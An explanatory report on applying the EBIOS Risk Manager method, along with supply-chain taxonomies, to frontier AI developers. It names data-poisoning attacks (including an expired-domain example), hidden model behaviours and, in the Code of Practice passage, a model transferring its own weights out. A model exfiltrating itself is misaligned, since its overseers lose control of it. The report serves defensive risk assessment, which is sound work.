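# Structured risk assessment of frontier AI developers and their supply chains

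## What is being assessed, and why does the supply chain belong in it?

In a structured risk assessment, assessors follow fixed steps to work out what an organisation must protect, who or what could do harm, how the harm would unfold, and which measures are worth paying for. Security specialists devised most of these assessment methods for ordinary computer systems. One of them is EBIOS Risk Manager, a five-workshop method that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, publishes with the support of Club EBIOS, an association of practitioners.

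A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary at one year behind the state of the art. Much of a developer's work relies on rented machines and on code and data produced by others, and its models are built into other companies' products. An assessment that covers only the developer's internal operations would miss these parts of the supply chain.

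### From data to a running model

To build a model, the developer first gathers text, program code and images from the web, licenses some collections of data and pays contractors to write or label more. Its engineers then run a training program that compares the model's predictions with the data and adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, to make the next prediction slightly better. No programmer writes the weights, and nobody can read off from them in plain terms what the model will do. Training takes an enormous amount of computation. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

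A second phase, post-training, refines the model for particular tasks, partly using human ratings of its answers. Gains in capability come increasingly from this phase, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the same report. Testers, some from outside the company, then probe the model for dangerous abilities and failures. To serve the model to customers, the developer copies the weights onto machines in one or more data centres and adds software around them: standing instructions (the "system prompt"), filters, search tools, and an interface that accepts requests.

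Model weights are expensive to produce, but they are files, and anyone who has them and enough suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's filters and train it further. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), risks spread internationally and irreversibly once weights are public, and the safeguards on them are relatively easy to remove. That passage concerns models that developers release deliberately, but a thief who published stolen weights would create the same situation.

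### The parties along the way

In February 2025, for the AI Action Summit in Paris, the French agency ANSSI issued *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a joint high-level risk analysis that agencies of 18 other countries co-signed. It describes the AI supply chain as resting on three pillars: computing capacity; AI models and software libraries; and data. The firms behind each pillar differ considerably in how good their own security is, and the same firm may be involved in more than one pillar.

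Computing capacity means chips and the data centres that house them. Sheh and Geappen, whose supply chain taxonomy appears below, cite an analysis by the economists Gambacorta and Shreeti that Nvidia's chips have few substitutes, because so much AI software depends on Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, and that Nvidia relies on one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. A stoppage at TSMC would delay a developer's work without exposing its secrets, whereas a break-in at a cloud provider could expose the model weights. ANSSI considers the compromise of hosting infrastructure a plausible and critical attack route at every stage of a system's life.

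The second pillar includes pre-trained models from other companies and code that the developer did not write. Programmers often build open-source libraries into larger frameworks, and those frameworks into AI systems, so one tampered library can endanger everything built on it.

Data is the pillar with the least visible owners. In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, Sheh and Geappen (2025) separate four roles: creators make or label the data, hosts store it, aggregators define a collection, and users train on it. An example attack shows why the separation matters. Many web-scale datasets are lists of links, and the aggregator stores none of the pages. If the owner of one linked site lets its domain expire, an attacker can register the domain and put up new content, and the next developer to download the dataset will train on the attacker's text. Neither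 the aggregator nor the original author has done anything unusual, and both may be unaware of the change.

Sheh and Geappen's full taxonomy has four components, each with a set of roles. Models have users, hosts and creators. Programs and infrastructure each have users, hosts, integrators and developers. One company can fill several roles, and several companies can share a role. They wrote it mainly for buyers with little AI expertise, such as a hospital, to help them work out whom to question. So far the taxonomy rests on reasoning, because they leave testing its usefulness to future work.

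In this report, a weight custodian is anyone who holds a working copy of the weights or controls the machines that store them. A deployer is an organisation that uses the developer's model in its own product or work. The table shows where the main parties fit in each scheme. These placements are an interpretation, since neither scheme was written specifically for frontier developers.

| Party | What it provides or receives | Pillar (ANSSI) | Role (Sheh and Geappen) |
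|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Processors and the platform for programming them | Computing capacity | Infrastructure developer |
| Cloud provider | Machines for training and serving | Computing capacity | Infrastructure host |
| Library maintainers | Code for training and serving | Models and software libraries | Program developer |
| Data contractor | Written examples, labels, ratings | Data | Data creator |
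| Outside evaluator | Test results, in return for access to the model | No clear place | No clear place |
| Weight custodian | A working copy of the weights, or control of its storage | Models, or computing capacity | Model host or infrastructure host |
| Deployer | Access to the model, for its own product or work | No clear place | Model user, often program integrator |

The table has gaps for two reasons. Sheh and Geappen define the supply chain as whatever contributes to a system's final output, which excludes evaluators who only observe. But to someone planning to steal the weights, an evaluator with deep access is as attractive a target as a supplier. The three pillars cover what the developer depends on but not the deployers downstream, and a risk assessment of the whole company needs to cover both.

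ANSSI and its co-signatories also classify AI-specific attacks. Poisoning alters training data or the model's parameters, extraction recovers confidential data or parameters from a trained model, and evasion alters an input so that the system misbehaves. Their main risk scenarios are broader and cover compromise of the hosting infrastructure, attacks through a supplier, movement between connected systems, human and organisational failures, and malfunctions caused by tampering with the training data. The analysis does not rate the severity or likelihood of these scenarios, and it does not cover attackers' use of AI. It recommends mapping the supply chain, including datasets, and tracking every connection between the AI system and the rest of the network.

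Official work on how to record such a map is recent. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI "software bill of materials", a structured list of a system's components and dependencies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the document groups these elements into seven clusters. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a warning that it will probably change as the technology does. Such a list helps a buyer trace a faulty component, but it is not an inspection of how the system was built.

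### Risk, severity, likelihood and what remains

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019), the English edition of the French method, defines it more narrowly as the possibility that a feared event occurs and affects the organisation's missions. A feared event is a harmful breach of something the organisation must protect, such as the disclosure of a model's weights, whatever its cause.

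Severity is an estimate of how large and intense the effects would be, on a scale that might run from negligible to maximum. ISO defines likelihood as the "chance of something happening", which people may measure or judge, and may express in words or numbers. ANSSI allows it to mean either feasibility or probability. A foreign intelligence service may be well able to steal a model but unlikely to do so this year because it has no plan to try, so a team that mixes the two meanings will produce ratings that nobody can compare. Severity and likelihood together give the level of risk, but the definitions do not specify a formula for combining them.

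Residual risk is what remains after the organisation has taken its measures. ANSSI defines it as a risk *scenario* that remains after treatment, so it includes only scenarios that somebody has written down. *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC 27005, 2022) adds in a note that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. The wider definition is safer for a company whose product gets its behaviour from training, because a list of remaining scenarios can be short either when the team has treated the risks well or when it has identified few of them.

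### The steps, and how information security applies them

Under ISO 31000, an organisation first sets the scope, context and criteria for judging risks. Risk assessment then has three steps: identification, analysis and evaluation. Treatment follows, and consultation, monitoring and record-keeping continue throughout. ISO/IEC 27005 applies the same sequence to information security risks, such as an intruder copying a model's weights from a rented data centre.

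Identification means finding and describing the risk. The team records who the intruder might be, the event, its causes and its possible consequences, and names a risk owner, who has the authority to manage the risk and is accountable for it. The 2022 edition offers two approaches to finding risks. PECB, a training and certification company, explains that the event-based approach starts at a high level, with the sources of risk and the parties they could affect. The asset-based approach starts at a more detailed level, with particular machines and files. A team that uses only the asset-based approach can list every server in its own building and still miss the data centre it rents.

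The team analyzes the risk by estimating the theft's likelihood and consequences and deriving a level of risk from them. It then evaluates the risk by comparing that level with the criteria it set at the outset and ranking the theft among the other risks. If the team set the criteria later, it could decide what is acceptable after seeing what would be expensive.

The developer can treat the risk by avoiding it, which means keeping the weights out of that data centre. It can also lower the likelihood with encryption and tighter access, share the cost through insurance or a contract, or knowingly retain the risk. Reducing the consequences is another option, but it is the hardest one for weights, because once a copy has left, the developer cannot get it back. The team then checks its chosen controls against the reference list in a related standard, ISO/IEC 27001, and writes a treatment plan.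 The risk owners approve the plan and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. If they find it too high, the team treats the risk further or assesses it again.

Under ISO 31000, a company may take on more risk to pursue an opportunity, but ISO/IEC 27005 excludes that option for information security risks. A frontier developer takes risks for gain whenever it trains a more capable model. A security assessment can therefore help the developer decide how to protect the new model, but it is not meant to determine whether to build it.

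### A model, a system, an organisation with its partners

An assessor can apply these steps to a model, a system or an organisation. The model is the smallest of the three, and assessors test it by giving it questions and scoring its answers to see what it can and will do. The system includes the model and its prompts, filters, search tools and connections. The organisation is the largest, and includes staff, machines, decisions and outside partners. ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2024) can be used to study an organisation, an information system or a product. This is the current French edition, which the agency revised to conform fully to ISO/IEC 27005.

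Even a single model can be hard to delimit. Sheh and Geappen point out that a buyer often cannot tell whether the "model" on offer is one trained network or a bundle of networks and hand-written rules, and they count as a model whatever its creator treats as one self-contained unit. For a whole organisation, ANSSI draws the boundary by responsibility. A component is a supporting asset, meaning something the organisation's valuable information and processes depend on, if the sponsor of the study is responsible for it, and a stakeholder if someone else is. If a developer moves its training from its own data centre to a rented one, the machines therefore change from supporting assets to stakeholders, but the study must still cover them.

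The French EBIOS method uses "stakeholder" more narrowly than ISO 31000, which applies the word to anyone a decision affects. A pensioner who loses money to a fraudster using a chatbot is a stakeholder under ISO 31000. She would hardly count as one in EBIOS, which looks for parties that interact with the studied object in its normal operation. EBIOS maps the routes an attacker could take into that object, and it covers harm to people outside only through the severity scale, if at all.

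Brundage and colleagues argue for assessing the largest of the three objects. They warn of "abstraction errors", wrong conclusions that come from treating a part as if it were enough to judge the whole, and they trace risk to the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance. They add that harm can arise from a model that the company never offers to the public. Someone else can repeat a test of a model, but a judgement on a company depends on what it lets the assessor see, and Brundage and colleagues concede that the two highest of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible. These limits are a good reason to keep testing models, but a small invented case shows why assessment should not stop there.

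A developer supplies a hospital with an assistant for its doctors. Questions about doses go to a specialised medical model hosted by an outside company. When the host does not respond, the software silently passes the question to a general model. Sheh and Geappen describe such a fallback. In this example, with invented numbers, the medical model answers 2 in 100 dose questions wrongly and the general model 15 in 100, and the host is down 1% of the time.

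Testers examine the medical model, correctly measure the 2 per cent error rate and approve it. Testing the complete system on a day when the host is up gives the same figure, and the average over a whole year is only slightly higher, at about 2.1 per cent. The harm occurs during the hours of the outage, when neither model has changed but errors are more than seven times as frequent and doctors trust the answers as much as they did the day before.

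The outage may be accidental or deliberate. ANSSI gives a denial-of-service attack on the target's cloud supplier as an example of an intermediate step towards an attacker's goal. EBIOS scenarios cover only intentional acts, and the method leaves accidents to the standards and rules that the organisation already applies. Either way, the team finds the problem by asking what happens when the host fails and who would notice. Sheh and Geappen suggest a cheap remedy, in which the hospital forbids the silent switch in its contract and the screen tells the doctor when a model other than the medical one is answering.

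## How does EBIOS Risk Manager turn an organisation into ranked risk scenarios?

In EBIOS Risk Manager, a team works through five workshops that begin with the organisation's missions and end with a short list of attacks, each placed on a grid of severity against likelihood. The team settles what the organisation exists to do and who would want to harm it before discussing technical details such as servers or passwords.

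ANSSI pictures the method as a pyramid. The two lower layers are basic security hygiene and the laws and standards that apply to the organisation. They deal with the most common risks, including accidents, and the team handles them by compliance, checking whether each required measure is in place. The top layer deals with deliberate attacks, especially targeted or sophisticated ones, for which the team writes scenarios. This saves a good deal of work, because the team doesn't need to write a scenario to justify a basic measure such as making backups.

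The table sets out the workshops. The CISO is the chief information security officer.

| Workshop | Inputs | Participants | Outputs | Suggested time and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and security baseline | Purpose of the study, map of the information system | Top management, business teams, CISO, IT department | Business values, supporting assets, feared events with severity, gaps in the baseline | 1 to 3 half-days; 5 to 10 business values, 1 to 3 supporting assets for each |
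| 2. Risk sources | Missions and business values | Top management (at least at the end), business teams, CISO, perhaps a threat analyst | Priority pairs of risk source and target objective, secondary pairs to watch | 2 hours to 1 day; 3 to 6 pairs |
| 3. Strategic scenarios | Results of workshops 1 and 2, map of partners | Business teams, functional architects, CISO, someone who knows the contracts | Critical stakeholders, strategic scenarios with severity, measures for partners | 1 to 3 half-days; 1 to 3 attack paths for each pair |
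| 4. Operational scenarios | Results of workshops 1 to 3, maps of applications and networks | CISO, IT department, perhaps a security specialist | Operational scenarios with likelihood | 1 to 3 half-days; at most two rounds between workshops 3 and 4 |
| 5. Risk treatment | Baseline, scenarios, measures for partners | As in workshop 1 | Treatment strategy and plan, residual risks, monitoring | 2 to 4 half-days |

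The meetings take between three and seven and a half working days in total, excluding preparation and writing up. The limits of three to six pairs and one to three paths per pair leave a team with 3 to 18 risks. The team does most of the selection in the first two workshops, before anyone has looked at how an attack would work.

ANSSI follows one invented company through the whole method. It is a biotechnology firm that makes vaccines, and its digital security is poor.

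### Business values, feared events and the baseline

The firm's team lists three business values: the research and development process, the manufacturing process, and the information used for quality control and tracing batches. For each, it lists a few supporting assets, such as file servers and production machinery. Some of the research data is on servers at outside laboratories, which the team returns to in workshop 3.

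The team then asks what would follow if each business value lost its availability, integrity, confidentiality or traceability. At this stage there is no attacker in the picture. The answers are the feared events, and the team rates each of them from 1 to 4:

| Business value | Feared event | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Loss or destruction of research information | 3 |
| Research and development | Alteration of research information, leading to a wrong vaccine formula | 3 |
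| Research and development | Leak of research information | 3 |
| Research and development | Interruption of vaccine tests for more than a week | 2 |
| Manufacturing | Leak of manufacturing know-how | 2 |
| Manufacturing | Interruption of production or distribution for more than a week at the peak of an epidemic | 4 |
| Traceability and control | Alteration of quality-control results, leading to a breach of health standards | 4 |

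At level 1 (minor), operations are unaffected. At level 2 (significant), performance suffers but nobody is in danger. At level 3 (serious), the firm survives with serious difficulty, and people may come to harm. At level 4 (critical), the firm can no longer carry out some or all of its activity and will probably not survive. Two of the interruptions have a minimum duration because ANSSI recommends stating how long a loss must last before the rating applies.

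The scale combines harm to the firm with harm to other people, so its ratings can look odd. A wrong vaccine formula gets the same 3 as a leak that affects the firm's finances and governance. ANSSI's supplement to the guide offers an optional fifth level, "catastrophic", for organisations whose failure could do great damage to the outside world. It covers lasting damage to a whole sector, a state that can no longer perform a vital function, and critical effects on public safety. A frontier AI developer would need that level, because a bankruptcy and a public disaster can receive the same rating on the four-level scale.

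The last task in workshop 1 is the security baseline. The team lists every relevant rule and standard, marks each as applied, applied with restrictions or not applied, and explains the gaps. The vaccine firm has two gaps against ANSSI's hygiene guide. Administrators of its business software share an account that isn't tied to a named person, because the product doesn't allow any other arrangement, and a working group is still drafting the backup policy.

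Under the 2024 edition, a team that finds very large gaps in the security baseline should stop there and fix them. ANSSI reasons that it makes little sense to assess sophisticated attacks on a system that is open to the most common ones. ANSSI also warns that the baseline takes up a large part of the analysis. A study with one page on the baseline and forty on the scenarios is probably incomplete.

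The first workshop also determines who will accept the residual risks at the end, so that the team cannot later look for someone willing to sign off on them.

### Risk sources and what they want

Workshop 2 pairs risk sources with target objectives because the same attacker may have different aims, which lead to different attacks. An activist, for example, may want to stop a vaccine campaign or to publish film of animal tests. To help a team find these pairs, the supplement describes eight attacker profiles, including states, organised crime, amateurs and the "avenger", who may be a dismissed employee. It also lists six kinds of objective, including spying and amusement. All eight profiles describe people with motives, so they may not cover every risk source if a trained model can act on its own.

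The team judges each pair by the attacker's motivation, resources and current activity in the sector. The vaccine firm considers four:

- A competitor wants to steal research in order to gain an advantage (high relevance).
- A hacktivist wants to sabotage the national vaccination campaign and discredit the authorities (moderate).
- A hacktivist wants to publish material about animal tests (low).
- A cyber-terrorist wants to alter the composition of vaccines (low).

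The 2024 edition replaces the terrorist with a cybercriminal who threatens to alter the vaccines unless the firm pays a ransom, and the relevance is still low. The team keeps two pairs, the competitor and the saboteur, which is one fewer than the suggested minimum, and sets the other two aside for now.

Under the 2024 edition, the team should write a reason beside every rating. In one of the edition's examples, anti-vaccine groups had become more active in the media when the national flu campaign resumed, which supports the rating for sabotage. In another, activists had broken into slaughterhouses twice in the past year but never into a laboratory, which keeps the rating for the animal-test pair low. A later team can check whether these reasons are still true, which it could not do if the record gave only "moderate".

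### Scoring the partners

An attacker who knows the firm's partners will look for the weakest link among them. Workshop 3 therefore starts with a score for each stakeholder, called its threat level. The formula is in methodological sheet 5 of ANSSI's supplement:

threat level = (dependency × penetration) / (maturity × trust)

The team scores each of the four criteria from 1 to 4. Dependency ranges from a relationship that no strategic function needs to one that is essential and cannot be replaced in the short term. Penetration ranges from no access, or ordinary user access to workstations, to administrator rights over the network's infrastructure or physical access to the server rooms. Maturity describes the partner's own security, from occasional informal rules to active risk management. Trust is lowest when the firm cannot assess the partner's intentions and highest when it knows those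 intentions well and they match its own. The result ranges from 1/16 to 16.

| Stakeholder | Dependency | Penetration | Maturity | Trust | Threat level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT service provider | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Laboratories | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Equipment suppliers | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Chemical suppliers | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Universities | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Healthcare institutions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
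| Wholesale distributors | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Regulators | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Pharmacies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 |

Three thresholds divide the scores into zones. The danger zone is above 2.5, and in principle no stakeholder should remain there. The control zone, from 0.9 to 2.5, calls for special vigilance and a plan to lower the score. The watch zone runs from 0.2 to 0.9, and the team can monitor stakeholders there without writing scenarios about them. Only the IT provider is in the danger zone, and four other stakeholders are in the control zone.

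These thresholds are specific to the example. Each organisation sets its own, often after scoring all its stakeholders. If it has no better basis, ANSSI suggests putting the top 10% of stakeholders in the danger zone and the next 40% in the control zone, which for nine stakeholders gives almost exactly the vaccine firm's result. This method ranks partners against each other, so one of the nine would fall in the danger zone whether all of them were excellent or all were terrible.

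According to the supplement, every partner in the danger and control zones must be included in the scenarios. In the worked example, however, the project manager keeps the IT provider, the laboratories and the equipment suppliers, but drops the universities and chemical suppliers after a discussion with the CISO. ANSSI justifies this by saying that scores assist a decision that belongs to management. A partner dropped at this stage does not appear in the final grid unless a later round adds it back, so readers of a finished study should look for such exclusions.

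The team can already propose measures to lower these scores. The IT provider scores (3 × 4) / (2 × 2) = 3. If a security audit and an action plan raise its maturity from 2 to 3, its score falls to (3 × 4) / (3 × 2) = 2, and it moves from the danger zone to the control zone. The laboratories' score falls from 2.25 to 1.5 if the firm sends them only the data they need, instead of everything as it has usually done. The equipment suppliers' score falls from 2 to 1.3 if their technicians use maintenance equipment administered by the firm's own IT department.

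The firm expects all this to take 9 to 12 months. In the 2024 edition, ANSSI adds the condition that a measure may lower a score only if it is in place before the analysis continues, so the score stays at 3 until the provider has improved.

### From a partner to an attack path

The team now takes the attacker's point of view and asks which business value to attack and which critical stakeholder would make that easier. It finds three paths for the competitor, who could open a channel to extract data directly from the research network, from the laboratories' system, or through the IT provider. It finds two for the hacktivist, who could stop production by compromising the equipment supplier's maintenance tools, or change the labels so that vaccines go to the wrong places.

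A strategic scenario contains all the paths for one pair, and its severity comes from the feared events in workshop 1. The competitor's scenario gets a 3. The hacktivist's gets a 4, because the team assumes the worst case, an interruption of more than a week at the peak of an epidemic.

Every path in a scenario gets the scenario's severity rating. This is quick, but it hides differences between paths. For example, the laboratories hold only part of the research, but a theft from them is rated as severe as a theft of all of it.

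### How likely is each path?

In workshop 4, the business teams leave and the technical staff turn each path into an operational scenario, a chain of actions on particular machines, sites and people. The supplement groups these actions into four phases called knowing, entering, finding and exploiting. For the direct theft of research, the vaccine firm's team sets out three methods of attack. In the first, the competitor gets in through a phishing email to the human resources department, a booby-trapped works council website or an existing hidden channel, then crosses an unpartitioned internal network. In the second, it bribes a researcher. In the third, it bribes a cleaner to plug a prepared USB key into a research computer after hours.

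Likelihood has four levels in the example. V1 means that the attacker has little chance of reaching the objective, V2 that he could reach it, V3 that he probably will and V4 that he almost certainly will. The supplement uses "likelihood" to mean feasibility, so the rating estimates whether an attack would succeed if someone tried it. Theft through the IT provider gets a V4 because the provider has extensive access rights and weak security. The team also considers the attacker's motivation and resources when it scores the actions, so the rating partly reflects his intentions.

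ANSSI offers three ways to reach a rating. In the express method, the team rates the whole scenario directly. In the standard method, the team scores each action for its chance of success and carries a running score along the chain. The running score at any action is the lower of the action's own score and the highest running score among the actions that lead to it. The hardest step therefore limits the score of each method of attack, and the scenario takes the highest of these scores because the attacker picks the most promising method. On the network route, several late actions score 4, but the running score stays at 3 because an earlier step was harder. The routes using the bribed cleaner and the bribed researcher end at 2 and 1, so the scenario as a whole gets V3.

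The advanced method also scores technical difficulty. The network route is the hardest of the three to carry out, and its rating drops to V2. The other two routes are also rated V2, as is the scenario overall. The same attack on the same firm is therefore "very likely" (V3) or "likely" (V2) depending on which scoring method the team chose. The guide's final grid uses V3.

The standard rule also overstates the likelihood that long attack chains succeed. Suppose an attack needs ten independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success. All ten succeed less than 3% of the time, yet the cumulative rating stays at "very high", the level for chances above 60%. ANSSI acknowledges the problem and suggests lowering the rating by one level for chains of about ten steps, but the rating in this example would still be far too high. Ordinal ratings are even harder to defend when there are few past cases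 to check them against.

### The grid and the treatment plan

Management returns for workshop 5. Each attack path, combined with its operational scenario, is now a risk scenario with a severity and a likelihood. The team places the five risk scenarios on a grid. The two lower rows, for minor and significant severity, are empty.

| | V1 Rather unlikely | V2 Likely | V3 Very likely | V4 Nearly certain |
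|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Critical | R5: hacktivist alters vaccine labels | R4: hacktivist stops production through the equipment supplier | | |
| 3 Serious | | R2: competitor steals research from the laboratories | R1: competitor steals research directly | R3: competitor steals research through the IT provider |

Management has to divide the grid into three classes of risk, because the grid alone does not show whether R4 is worse than R1. Management can accept a low risk as it is and tolerate a moderate one under supervision. A high risk is unacceptable, and the organisation must either reduce it soon or give up all or part of the activity.

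The team then reviews the scenarios to find the actions where better security would hinder the attacker most. Each measure goes into a treatment plan with a person responsible, the likely obstacles, a cost and a deadline. Phishing training should take 6 months, and encrypting and partitioning the research data should take 9. Adding security clauses to the contracts with providers and laboratories will take 18 months, because the firm can add them only as each contract comes up for renegotiation.

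R3 remains high even after the planned measures. The IT provider objects to them because they would change the way it works. The firm is considering either replacing the provider or buying a share in it to gain influence over its security. The improvement from 3 to 2 in workshop 3 therefore depended on the provider as well as the firm. Management has also kept, for now, a risk in the class that the method calls unacceptable. The example doesn't give an end date, which an outside reader would want to know.

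In this workshop, ANSSI also advises the team to check whether any severe feared event has been left without a scenario. The worked example does not include this check. Its five risks cover only two of the seven feared events, the leak of research and the interruption of production or distribution. The falsification of quality-control results, which the firm rated critical, has no scenario. The team had set aside the most obvious candidate to cause such an event, the cyber-terrorist, in workshop 2 for low relevance.

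Management considers that threat a major concern and does ask for it to be monitored. Following ANSSI's advice, the team could also repeat workshops 2, 3 and 4 to fill the gap. The 2024 edition moves part of the check earlier, to the end of workshop 2, when the team matches every feared event with a pair and vice versa.

### Accidents, intent and the calendar

Most of the changes in version 1.5, published in September 2024, are clarifications. ANSSI explains on the closing page that the revision draws on practitioners' experience, and lists new terms. The "security continuous improvement plan" is now the "risk treatment plan", the "entity or person responsible" is the "owner", and the "summary of risk scenarios" is the "evaluation of risks". A stakeholder's threat level is now its *niveau de dangerosité* (roughly, "level of dangerousness"). ANSSI stresses that a high level doesn't imply ill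 will by the stakeholder, only that an attacker could exploit the relationship. Version 1.5 also permits more than six pairs for complex systems.

The method still separates accidents from attacks, but a team that finds an unintentional risk while studying the baseline or the feared events may now add it to the grid, using a feared event and a quick estimate of likelihood. The outage at the hospital's model host in the earlier example could therefore appear beside the attacks, but only if the baseline contained a rule about failover or someone happened to think of it, because the later workshops all start from an attacker with an objective. This is reasonable for a conventional system, since decades of standards cover fires, power cuts and lost backups. The baseline covers much less for a company whose product can fail in ways that no standard yet describes.

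The review schedule also assumes stability. An organisation seeking formal accreditation for an information system usually revisits the entire study every three years and the operational scenarios every year. Teams may choose other intervals, but they should update the study at once if a new threat appears or if the studied object or its partners change significantly. The 2024 edition adds continuous monitoring and suggests dividing the work, with the legal department watching for new regulation and the IT department for new vulnerabilities. A developer that treats each new model as a significant change will update its study far more often than the schedule requires. Otherwise, its list of business values may be three years old and describe models it no longer runs.

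### An earlier toolbox for AI companies

EBIOS was not written for AI developers. To find methods that might suit them, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. They focused on companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and on harms on the scale of millions of deaths or severe disruption of the global order. They most strongly recommended risk taxonomies, risk matrices and the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining experts' forecasts.

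EBIOS includes techniques similar to several of Koessler and Schuett's ten. Its final grid is a risk matrix, its lists of attackers and objectives are small taxonomies, and workshops 3 and 4 are a form of scenario analysis. EBIOS also sets the order of a team's work and specifies the participants and outputs, whereas Koessler and Schuett advise companies to use several techniques together but do not specify when to use any of them.

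The review includes techniques with a broader scope than EBIOS. System-theoretic process analysis starts from an undesired event and examines how the controls meant to prevent it could fail, which doesn't require an attacker. Bow tie analysis diagrams the causes of a risk on one side and its consequences on the other, with controls for both, so the team also has to plan what to do if prevention fails.

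Koessler and Schuett also doubted that fault trees and event trees alone, which break a failure down into branching steps, could give much insight into catastrophic AI risks, because those risks arise from interacting technical, economic and political factors. The attack graphs in workshop 4 are similar enough to these trees that the same doubt applies. They are better suited to analysing the theft of a file than a harm that builds up across many organisations without any of them intending it.

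The review described itself as a starting point. It left out established information-security techniques such as red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and called its ten techniques insufficient without tests of what the models can do and tend to do. EBIOS has no workshop for such tests either.

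## What does a frontier AI developer have to protect, and from whom?

A team applying EBIOS Risk Manager to a frontier AI developer starts by defining the company's purpose, as the vaccine firm's team did. A typical developer trains new models, provides them to users and decides which are safe enough to release. Anything the company needs for one of these tasks is a candidate for the list of business values.

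Some expensive or prized things fail that test. Processors matter only because training and serving run on them, so they are supporting assets. ANSSI counts damage to image and trust as a kind of impact, along with effects on missions, people and the environment, governance, finances and legal position, so reputation isn't a business value either. The seven values proposed below are within the suggested range of five to ten.

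### Seven business values

| Business value | Main supporting assets | Feared event |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Storage servers, processors that load the weights, staff with access | Confidentiality: an outsider holds a complete copy of the most capable model |
| Algorithmic know-how | Code repositories, records of experiments, researchers | Confidentiality: a rival knows how to train a comparable model |
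| Integrity of training | Data stores, training code, the computing cluster | Integrity: a finished model has a hidden behaviour that nobody at the company chose |
| The model's intended behaviour | Written specification, system prompt, filters | Integrity: for more than a day, the model in service gives dangerous help that the specification forbids |
| Service to users | Serving data centres, request interface, account system | Availability: all users lose access for more than a day |
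| User data | Conversation logs, account database, backups | Confidentiality: the conversations of a large share of users become public |
| Trustworthiness of test results | Test questions, testing environment, stored results | Traceability: nobody can establish which version of the model produced the results behind a release decision |

The feared events leave out the cause, as EBIOS requires. For example, an outsider could get a copy of the weights through a burglary, a bribed engineer or a file sent to the wrong address. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also allows for a range of causes. It counts accidental leaks among insider threats, and its definition of exfiltration covers both an unauthorised party gaining access to the weights and a model transferring its own weights. The Code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose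 models to comply with the EU's AI Act. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

The weights and the intended behaviour need separate rows because one can fail while the other is intact. A checksum, a short number computed from a file, shows whether anyone has altered the weights, but it can't detect a change in behaviour caused by a different system prompt or a new tool. To notice when the model departs from its intended behaviour, the company needs a written statement of what it intended. Developers who sign the Code give the EU's AI Office such a statement, covering the principles the model should follow, their order of priority, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt.

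Training has its own row because an attacker can spoil a model before there are any finished weights to steal or alter. Know-how differs from the other values because much of it is in people's heads. ANSSI's catalogue of supporting assets includes employees, meetings and informal conversations as well as servers. A team that lists only the code repository will miss the researcher who remembers which experiments failed.

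Test results are the least familiar entry for a security team. A developer can't judge a model by reading its weights, so it relies on tests to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Under the European Commission's Code, a developer must justify in a report why the risks of a new model are acceptable, and revise the report if something undermines that justification. Test results can become worthless even if nobody alters them, for example if the test questions are in the training data. Records of the tests help an outsider notice such problems. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the developer must keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after the model reaches the market.

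### How the list compares with the SL5 draft

A shorter list appears in the work of Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, a degree of protection that could plausibly stop the best-resourced attackers in the world. The draft names four critical assets:

- "covered models", meaning frontier models that pass capability thresholds set by the developer
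- research and software that would help someone else to build comparable models
- inputs, which an attacker could poison
- outputs, which a rival could use to copy a model

The draft's covered models correspond to the weights in the table above, its research and software to the know-how, and its inputs to the integrity of training. Its outputs have no row in the table, but a developer worried about copying could add them as an eighth value. The draft does not list intended behaviour, service to users, user data or test results, and its security objectives are confidentiality, integrity and availability, but not traceability. The difference is partly due to the main use case Thiergart and colleagues had in mind, a laboratory close to automating its own research, whose models are worth more for the work they do inside the company than for answering customers.

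Leaving test results off the scheme's list of assets is harder to justify, because the scheme depends on them to determine which models are "covered". A model becomes covered when it passes a capability threshold, which the developer checks by testing it. If fraud or a faulty test makes the score too low, the developer will not give the weights the protection they need.

The choice of assets also affects costs. Thiergart and colleagues set physical requirements for a site according to whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research methods. Adding an asset in workshop 1 can therefore change how the developer has to construct its buildings.

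### Harm to the company and harm to everyone else

ANSSI's single severity scale works when harm to the organisation and harm to other people rise together, as they would for a vaccine firm whose product made people ill. For a frontier developer, they can diverge. If a fire destroyed every copy of the weights, the company might collapse, but its users could move to another provider. If a thief copied the weights and used the model to attack hospitals, the company would still have its model, its staff and probably most of its customers.

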